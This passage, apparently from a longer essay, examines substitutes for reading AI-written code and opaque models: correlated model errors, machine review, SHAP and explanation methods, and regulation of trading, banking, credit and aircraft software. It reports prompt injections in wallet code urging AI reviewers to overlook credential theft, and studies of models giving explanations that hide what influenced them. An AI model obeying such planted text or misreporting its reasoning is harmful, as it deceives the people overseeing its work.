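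Software engineers knew long before language models that independently written programs can share errors. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, and ran them on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than expected by chance, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem hard. Language models have even more in common, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them.

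Using models from two companies may still help. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) is a computer-science paper that AI agents largely wrote. Its author had Anthropic's and OpenAI's models review each other's work. Lean then checked the technical details, and the author read the main text and checked the main definitions and statements. This division of labour is sensible because Lean's kernel doesn't share the models' blind spots, and a person reads the part that the kernel can't check.

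Attackers can also include instructions for AI reviewers in the changes they submit. EconoTimes reported in November that six proposed changes to cryptocurrency wallets contained code for stealing credentials and text urging AI reviewers to overlook it. The projects had not merged any of them. Human reviewers can be fooled too, but they don't usually follow instructions in a comment in the code they are checking. If many companies use the same reviewing model, a trick that works against one company will probably work against the others.

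### Explaining a decision after the fact

When a model rejects a loan application, neither a proof nor a code review will tell the applicant why. Lenders often use SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It divides the credit for a forecast among the inputs, using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for sharing out a team's winnings:

$$\text{credit for a fact}=\text{average, over all orders, of the change when that fact is added}$$

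Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default for the average applicant. Given only that one applicant, Ana, has missed payments, it predicts 30%. Given only that she has large debts, it predicts 20%, and given both facts, it predicts 50%. If the missed payments are included first, they add 20 points and the debts add another 20. If the debts are included first, they add 10 points and the missed payments add 30. Averaging the two orders gives 25 points to the missed payments and 15 to the debts, which together account for the whole rise from 10% to 50%.

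The arithmetic is sound, but someone has to decide how to run the model with a fact left out. Most models need a value for every input, so the software fills the gaps with values from other people. If it picks them at random, the model may end up scoring a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. If it picks values that usually go with the known facts, the explanation can attribute part of the score to a postcode merely because postcodes predict income, even when the model ignores them. Both choices are defensible, and they can produce different explanations for the same applicant.

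In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often gave different answers about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods, and some used the one they preferred. A lender could likewise choose the explanation least likely to provoke a complaint.

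*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, showed how a dishonest lender could go further. LIME, another explanation method, makes small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Both methods therefore test the model on many made-up people. The researchers built a model that could usually recognise these artificial cases. It used race to decide real cases and an irrelevant fact to decide artificial ones, and the explanations then often pointed to the irrelevant fact. This worked more reliably on LIME than on SHAP. An inspector who could read the model would have found the trick immediately.

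Rudin objects to such explanations even when everyone is honest. She argues that an explanation that always matched the model would be the model, so nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and no one knows which one. Her example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrests. Journalists fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. But COMPAS seems to use age in a more complicated way than their formula allowed, so the effect of race may have come from the formula. Because COMPAS is secret, neither side could inspect it to find out.

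Her argument is strongest for decisions about individuals. An engineer who uses SHAP to look for mistakes, by contrast, can tolerate some wrong explanations. If SHAP attributes a pneumonia prediction mostly to the brand of the X-ray machine, the engineer can run a test to find out whether the model relies on the brand.

Language models explain themselves in fluent sentences, which are more persuasive than a list of points but no more certain to be faithful. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model acknowledged the hint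 about 25% of the time. Newer models may acknowledge such influences more often, but the experiments show why a company has to test explanations by changing an input and seeing whether the decision and the stated reason change together.

Models' accounts of code can be unfaithful in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude was asked to write a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps identical records on several servers using a published method called Raft. Claude more or less reproduced the textbook description of Raft, which passed every formal check but was little like Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program. A programmer who relied on one would have learned how systems like Etcd usually work, and might have looked for a fault in the wrong place.

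*AfterVibe* proposes testing a plain-language description of a program by writing another program from the description alone. If the new program behaves like the original, the description has captured what matters. But a description can pass this test and still be no help in finding a mistake. If a payroll program leaves out overtime, a program written from an accurate description of it will leave out overtime too.

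### Which uses of reading the substitutes cover

| Use of reading | Formal proof | Machine reviewer | After-the-fact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Excellent, for the property proved | Good, except for shared blind spots | Suggests what to test |
| Changing the artifact | Good, if behaviour must stay the same | Can check the change | Useful if faithful |
| Assigning responsibility | Separates faulty code from a faulty specification | Can leave a record of objections | Weak, because explanations disagree |
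| Noticing a wrong specification | Poor, though attempting a proof can expose gaps | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the reason is absurd |
| Learning from the artifact | Poor | Poor | Some, if faithful |

Proof makes it easier to assign responsibility. If a verified program does harm, either it ran outside the conditions the proof assumed or the specification allowed the harm, and a company can record who approved the assumptions and who approved the specification. It can't divide responsibility this way for a program that has only passed a machine review. *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, by practitioners at threedots.tech, holds that whoever ships code is accountable for it, even if an agent wrote it. They often skip reading code that only controls how a page looks, but they read the critical parts.

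Yet code that controls how a page looks is also hard to specify. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, compares databases to a car's engine and user interfaces to its seats. Engineers can state precisely what an engine must do, but there is no formula for a comfortable seat. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". For much of the software that customers see, those properties will not include doing what customers want, and people will find out whether it does by using it.

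Reading has no good substitute when the goal is to learn, because a person has to do the learning. An agent's proof that a fast function matches a slow one doesn't show a programmer why the function is fast or where else the same trick would work. That is why Sernau's team wrote a readable edition of the Riemann proof after the kernel had accepted the original.

Good substitutes will also make unreadable artifacts more competitive. In the earlier worked example, a firm with unreadable code saved 15% of revenue and lost an average of 2.5% to failures. If proofs cut its yearly risk of failure from 5% to 1%, the average loss would fall to 0.5% and the firm's advantage would grow from 12.5 points to 14.5, less the cost of the proofs. Society would also gain from fewer failures. But the firm's accounts would not include the knowledge that engineers there and elsewhere no longer gained from reading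 its code.

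## The record of audit rules: what they demand and what they change

A firm that gives up readable code keeps the savings, while other people bear part of the cost of its failures. Regulators can change that calculation by attaching conditions to an artifact's use. Their rules ask for four different things, and only one of them directly requires people to understand the artifact:

| What the rule asks for | Example | Can an unreadable artifact comply? |
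|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Compliance staff must know in general how their firm's trading algorithms work | Only if somebody can explain it well enough |
| Limits on behaviour | A trading firm must block any order above a set value | Yes |
| Records | A trading firm must date, approve and record every important change to an algorithm | Yes |
| Approval of the tool | An aircraft maker may skip reviewing generated code if the generator has passed strict checks | Yes, but people must be able to examine the tool |

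### Trading: understanding an algorithm and blocking its orders

Since 2018, an EU regulation known as RTS 6 has set detailed rules for firms that trade by algorithm. It requires a firm's compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate, and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but in February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, published its interpretation of this duty for AI. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

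The words "general understanding" seem too weak to support that conclusion. A compliance officer can know which data a neural network uses, what its training rewarded and how large a position it may take without knowing why it sold a particular share. In the simulated market described earlier, an officer could have explained the programs' learning rule perfectly without knowing that they had learned to hold back from competing.

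The briefing is also non-binding, and national regulators don't have to give reasons for departing from it. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, still advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. The EU's AI Act adds little, because its strict duties apply to "high-risk" uses of AI and algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, which the EU reviews every year.

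RTS 6's pre-trade controls, by contrast, are binding, and they work even if no one understands the algorithm. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of each order, the number of messages they send, and how many times a strategy can repeat before it is switched off until a person turns it back on. The limit on repetition is aimed at runaway loops like the one at Knight Capital.

ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which are compulsory, from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. A trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, or get around it by splitting a blocked order. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends requiring the trader to take an active step, such as retyping the order. That would have made it harder for the trader behind the Nordic crash of 2022 to dismiss a list of warnings all at once.

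ESMA expects firms to apply the limits to the whole, or parent, order as well as to the smaller orders it is split into. Suppose a firm blocks any order above €1 million, and a trader mistakenly enters one for €400 million. If the firm checked only the smaller orders, an execution program could split it into 1,000 orders of €400,000, and all of them would pass.

A trading model that keeps learning can change a lot through adjustments that each seem too small to require a new test. A firm must retest an algorithm after every material change, and ESMA counts retraining a machine-learning component as a change that should prompt a new test. But if nightly recalibration made a model's typical order 1% bigger, its orders would double in 70 days, though no single night's change would look important. ESMA wants firms to manage this risk, which they can do by comparing today's model with the last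 one they tested instead of with yesterday's.

Binding limits don't always work either. Knight and Citigroup were already subject to such rules when their controls failed. Knight had a limit that wasn't connected to anything, and Citigroup's London desk had set its limits badly. In 2024 ESMA and the national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU and found that most firms had them, but practices differed and were not always robust.

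A regulator can check a trading limit much more easily than it can check understanding. An inspector can ask the firm to send an order far above the limit through a test system and see whether the system blocks it. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether a compliance officer understands a neural network.

### Banking: from the theory behind a model to its results

American bank regulators addressed the problem of opaque models earlier than most. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It asked banks to have every important model challenged by experts who had not built it. The experts were to check whether the model's predictions came true and to evaluate its "conceptual soundness", which included its design and the theory behind it.

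Banks took SR 11-7 seriously, although it was never a law, because examiners could criticise them for ignoring it. In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

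The new guidance still includes a role for independent experts, but they have less need to understand the model. They can still judge a model's soundness by reviewing the theory behind it, though for some models the regulators think it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank could compare an opaque credit model with a logistic regression, find that the two mostly agree and the opaque one predicts better, and accept it without being able to explain the cases where they differ.

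SR 26-2 also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. Oddly, this means it covers an ordinary regression that predicts defaults but not an AI agent that reads the same application and recommends refusing it. The regulators tell banks to choose suitable controls for such systems themselves. In the same announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

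The regulators promised a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", but there is no clear sign that they have issued it. The OCC did issue a framework for its own examiners in November. Following an executive order, OCC (2026) uses the term "super intelligence" for the technologies formerly called artificial intelligence. The agency wrote the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

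The framework ranks a system by the harm it could do, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Knight's failure supports this approach, since a very simple loop ruined the firm. But the framework gives banks little reason to prefer readable systems. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of many factors a bank may consider. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

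The formal demands have therefore weakened, although regulators are paying more attention. By June they had started asking about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that in September their umbrella group published questions examiners may ask and documents they may request. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who described growing efforts to contain the risks. Examination results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a bank that answers "we don't know how it works" suffers any consequences.

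### Credit: reasons for the person refused

Borrowers have stronger rights to an explanation than bank examiners do. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific main reasons or tell the consumer how to get them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender used. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that having an algorithm too complex to explain doesn't excuse a lender from these requirements.

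The official commentary on the rule describes a method that works well for traditional scorecards, which give points for each fact and add them up. The lender compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just qualified:

| Factor | Just-qualified average | Applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Current debts | 150 | 130 | 20 |
| Age of accounts | 90 | 85 | 5 |

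In this made-up case, the main reasons are late payments and, some way behind, debts. The shortfalls add up to the whole gap of 105 points. If the model instead treats debts as dangerous only for people with late payments, no fixed number of points belongs to debts. The lender then needs a method such as SHAP to divide the gap among the factors, and such methods have problems with faithfulness. A scorecard thus has an advantage under this law, because its reasons are exact and come directly from its points. But the commentary accepts various methods, so the law doesn't require a scorecard.

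The EU's highest court considered a similar right in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested the customer couldn't pay. The customer asked how the check worked. The court held that the company responsible for the check must explain, in terms the person can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. Handing over the algorithm or another complex formula is not enough. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

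So an opaque model might pass the test when a formula that any statistician could read might not. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that with two fewer missed payments, the answer would have been yes. The lender can find this out by rerunning the model with that number changed. The explanation is useful to the applicant and easy to check, but no one has to understand the whole model to give it.

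The AI Act goes further for credit scoring, which it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems to keep logs, produce output that lenders can interpret, and let a person oversee them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and the European Parliament and the member states then backed a new date of 2 December 2027. There is therefore no record yet of what the duties change.

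### Aircraft: code that people must be able to trace

Regulators demand much more of the software that flies a passenger aircraft. The usual way to get approval is to follow the DO-178C standard, which sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a crash and fewer for less critical software. Engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all the code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must make many of the checks.

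Reviewers read the source code to confirm that it does what the requirements ask, follows the project's coding rules and can be tested. The tests must then show that each condition in a decision makes a difference. Take a simplified rule for slowing down after landing:

```
if (on_ground and (braking or reverse_thrust))
```

There are eight combinations of true and false, but four well-chosen tests are enough:

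| On ground | Braking | Reverse thrust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | false |
| true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |

Only "on ground" differs between the top two rows, and the result changes with it. The same is true of braking in the first and third rows, and of reverse thrust in the third and last. If no test based on the requirements reaches a piece of code, the engineers have to find out why it is there. An aircraft maker that found something like Knight's abandoned Power Peg feature would have to remove it or show that nothing could switch it on by accident.

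The standard lets a maker skip reading generated code if the maker *qualifies* the tool that wrote it, which means establishing that the tool can be trusted to do the review's job. For a program that generates the most critical code, this is about as demanding as getting the flight software itself approved. Some makers still find it worthwhile. Engineers who use the code generator in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical systems, draw precise diagrams of what the software must do. They review those diagrams instead of the C code, so people still have a readable layer to check, as with FORTRAN.

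A language model would have great difficulty qualifying as a code generator. Assessors expect written requirements for the tool and tests that cover its internal workings, but nobody can write a requirement for each of a model's billions of weights. An engineer can still use a language model to write flight software, but the team then has to review and test the code as if a person had written it, which will take up much of the time the model saved.

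The aviation software standard DO-178C shows that a rule can keep code readable in a competitive industry. An airline can't fly passengers in an unapproved aircraft, so a maker gains nothing by skipping the checks to finish its software early, and its rivals have to pay for the same checks. But the standard doesn't guarantee safe aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019 after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor in each plane. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were wrong. American regulators had also delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own employees, which weakens oversight.

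### Proofs: journals, arXiv and Mathlib

Mathematics journals also act as gatekeepers, but they protect reputations and have no legal power. The *Annals of Mathematics*, which struggled for years with Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, has a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Referees check the human part in the traditional way. They might not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors. The authors must also supply their code with enough documentation for people to understand it.

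Volunteers screen submissions to arXiv, the website where mathematicians post papers before publication, but don't referee them. arXiv doesn't accept an AI program as an author. The people who sign a paper take responsibility for all of it, however they produced it, and must report significant use of AI tools. They can follow these rules without understanding everything they post.

Lean's library Mathlib has stricter rules. Contributors must disclose their use of AI and be able to explain and defend the code they submit. Human reviewers often ask for changes to code that the kernel already accepts, because it is badly organised, duplicates something or proves a theorem in too narrow a form. People have found the same faults in AI-written code elsewhere.

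But people can prove theorems without submitting them to Mathlib. Alpöge's archive was accepted without review by a journal or by Mathlib, and the AI-written library Tau Ceti offers another way to bypass the human readers. So Mathlib's standards can keep Mathlib readable, but they can't slow down the rest of mathematics.

### Do firms understand what they use?

The best evidence on how well firms understand their AI comes from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 75% of the 118 firms surveyed in 2024 were using AI, but nearly half of those had only a "partial understanding" of it. About a third claimed complete understanding, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Firms knew less about models they had bought than about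 those they had built. Most used some method of explaining their models, and SHAP was among the most popular.

These answers suggest that years of regulation have not made full understanding a condition of using AI in finance. They don't show that the firms were breaking any rule, because partial understanding may well satisfy a duty to have a general understanding, and the survey also covered insurers and other firms that don't trade by algorithm. The firms also rated their own understanding, and those that know the least about a model may be the least aware of what they are missing.

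The Bank of England published a new survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. Adoption had reached 86%, but firms made little use of AI for autonomous trading, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). Rules may have contributed to that caution, although a firm could also hold back because it fears losing money. The trend in bought-in models is less reassuring. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that more than half of the systems that matter most to firms use AI from outside suppliers. If firms still understand bought-in models less well, they may have the poorest understanding of systems where mistakes would do the most harm.

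ESMA expects a trading firm to understand, oversee and control any algorithm it buys, and to be able to switch it off without asking the supplier. The off switch is much easier to require in a contract, because a supplier can provide one without revealing how its product works.

It is harder to tell whether the duty to give reasons has kept lenders' models simple. Scorecards remain common, although the capital savings that Alonso and Carbó estimated would give lenders a motive to abandon them. But banks are slow to change for many reasons, and every American lender has had this duty since the 1970s, so there is no exempt group to compare them with. Larger businesses get a detailed written explanation only if they ask for one, so researchers could make a partial comparison by checking whether lenders use more complex models for them than for consumers. They would need to allow for other differences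 between business and consumer loans.

At least the duty hasn't kept complex models out. In a study of what a regulator should demand instead, Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess note that some American credit-card companies already use the kind of algorithm a loan officer couldn't read.

### Simple models or targeted audits

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) compare two policies. A regulator can require a lender to use a model simple enough to read in full, or it can allow any model as long as a short summary of the model's behavior meets certain conditions. The paper assumes that the regulator and the lender want different things, and that the regulator can't take in all of a complex model.

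Their main theoretical result depends on how complicated the disagreement is. Write $f_L$ for the model the lender would choose and $f_R$ for the one the regulator would like. When the two disagree about what the model should predict, allowing complex models and auditing them is better for the regulator if

$$\text{error in summarising }(f_L-f_R)\;<\;\text{error in summarising }f_R$$

where each summary may use only a few facts about the applicants. Suppose the ideal model combines 500 facts, and the regulator objects only to how the lender treats one of them. A summary can capture the disagreement almost perfectly, while a model built on a few facts would throw away most of the useful information. The regulator should then audit. If the two sides disagreed in hundreds of subtle ways, but a few facts were enough to predict well, it should require the simple model.

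The audit also has to cover the right inputs to the algorithm. Blattner and colleagues give the example of a company that worries that a hiring manager's algorithm is unfair to women. A college degree may explain most of the differences between applicants' scores, so an ordinary explanation would focus on degrees. But if the manager and the company disagree only about how to treat résumé gaps, the company learns more from checking how the algorithm uses them.

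They tested this on about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 facts to predict who would repay, and the regulator wanted smaller differences between white applicants and those from minorities. To summarise a model, the researchers took five facts and found the weights that best reproduced its scores. The regulator then set required weights, and the lender had to adjust its scores to match. Leaving out a constant, the adjustment is

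$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\big(w_j^{\text{required}}-w_j^{\text{actual}}\big)\,x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the applicant's value for each fact. In one version, the lender's model gave a weight of 0.256 to the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue, and the regulator required 0.143. For someone whose share was ten percentage points higher, the new model's predicted risk of default was therefore 1.1 points lower than before.

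With no rule, white applicants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to get a card:

| Policy | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no rule | 4.5 |
| Simple model with five facts | about 3.5 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 |
| Complex model, summary aimed at group differences | about 0 |

The simple model was also much worse at predicting who would repay. Blattner and colleagues found a similar pattern when the regulator cared about losses in a recession and the lender cared mostly about normal times. A well-designed audit of the complex model was better for both the regulator and the lender than requiring the simple one.

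This is a serious argument against requiring legibility for its own sake, but the comparison favours the audit in a few ways. The simple model in the comparison, a regression on five facts, is a very weak alternative. The readable model from FICO's contest would be a stronger one, but nobody has tested it this way. The regulator also gets a great deal of help, because the researchers chose the required weights by first building the complex model that the regulator would ideally want, using the same data as the lender. A real regulator would need the data, the staff and a precise idea of what it objects to. Auditors also have no reason to look for a problem that nobody has thought of, such as a model that has learned something false from a faulty record, whereas a person reading a simple model might notice it.

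But this kind of audit is harder to fool than the explanation methods that Slack and colleagues defeated. Their rigged model gave acceptable results only for made-up people. Here the summary comes from real applicants' scores, so the lender would have to lie about those scores. An inspector can compare them with the decisions customers received.

### Why some rules hold and others give way

Rules that require firms to understand their algorithms are the easiest to satisfy on paper. Under RTS 6, a firm assesses its own algorithms every year and writes a report, and a language model can now produce a fluent account of any algorithm in a few minutes. The regulator then has to judge whether the account is true, which may take the same expertise the firm lacked. An audit of the algorithm's behaviour can establish more, even though it requires less, as long as the regulator knows what behaviour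 to test.

Fines have been too small to make up for this. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 1% of the firm's previous-year revenue and far below the break-even fine in the earlier worked example. Knight's trading losses were a far stronger deterrent than its fine, but they came too late to change how it managed its code.

Firms might also move to countries with looser rules, but this is harder when a rule applies where the product is used. An EU firm that buys a trading algorithm from a supplier outside the EU remains solely responsible for following RTS 6. A lender with customers in Vienna can't avoid the Dun & Bradstreet ruling by writing its model in Singapore. But an industry can still grow faster in countries with looser rules, which gives governments a reason to relax their own.

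American regulators stopped threatening to criticize banks that didn't follow the SR 11-7 guidance after fifteen years, and the EU moved to delay the AI Act's credit-scoring duties before they took effect. Both had reasonable grounds, since the American guidance was a burden on small banks and the technical standards for the AI Act weren't ready. But a bank that had spent heavily on readable models because it expected strict rules would now be worse off than a rival that had waited.

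Aircraft approval has lasted better, partly because a crash is visible and passengers can't judge the software. But the power to reject work doesn't by itself keep it readable. Chip sign-off blocks faulty layouts but not PrefixRL's irregular adders. Mathlib's reviewers can reject code they can't follow, while Alpöge's archive contained nothing that Lean's kernel would reject.
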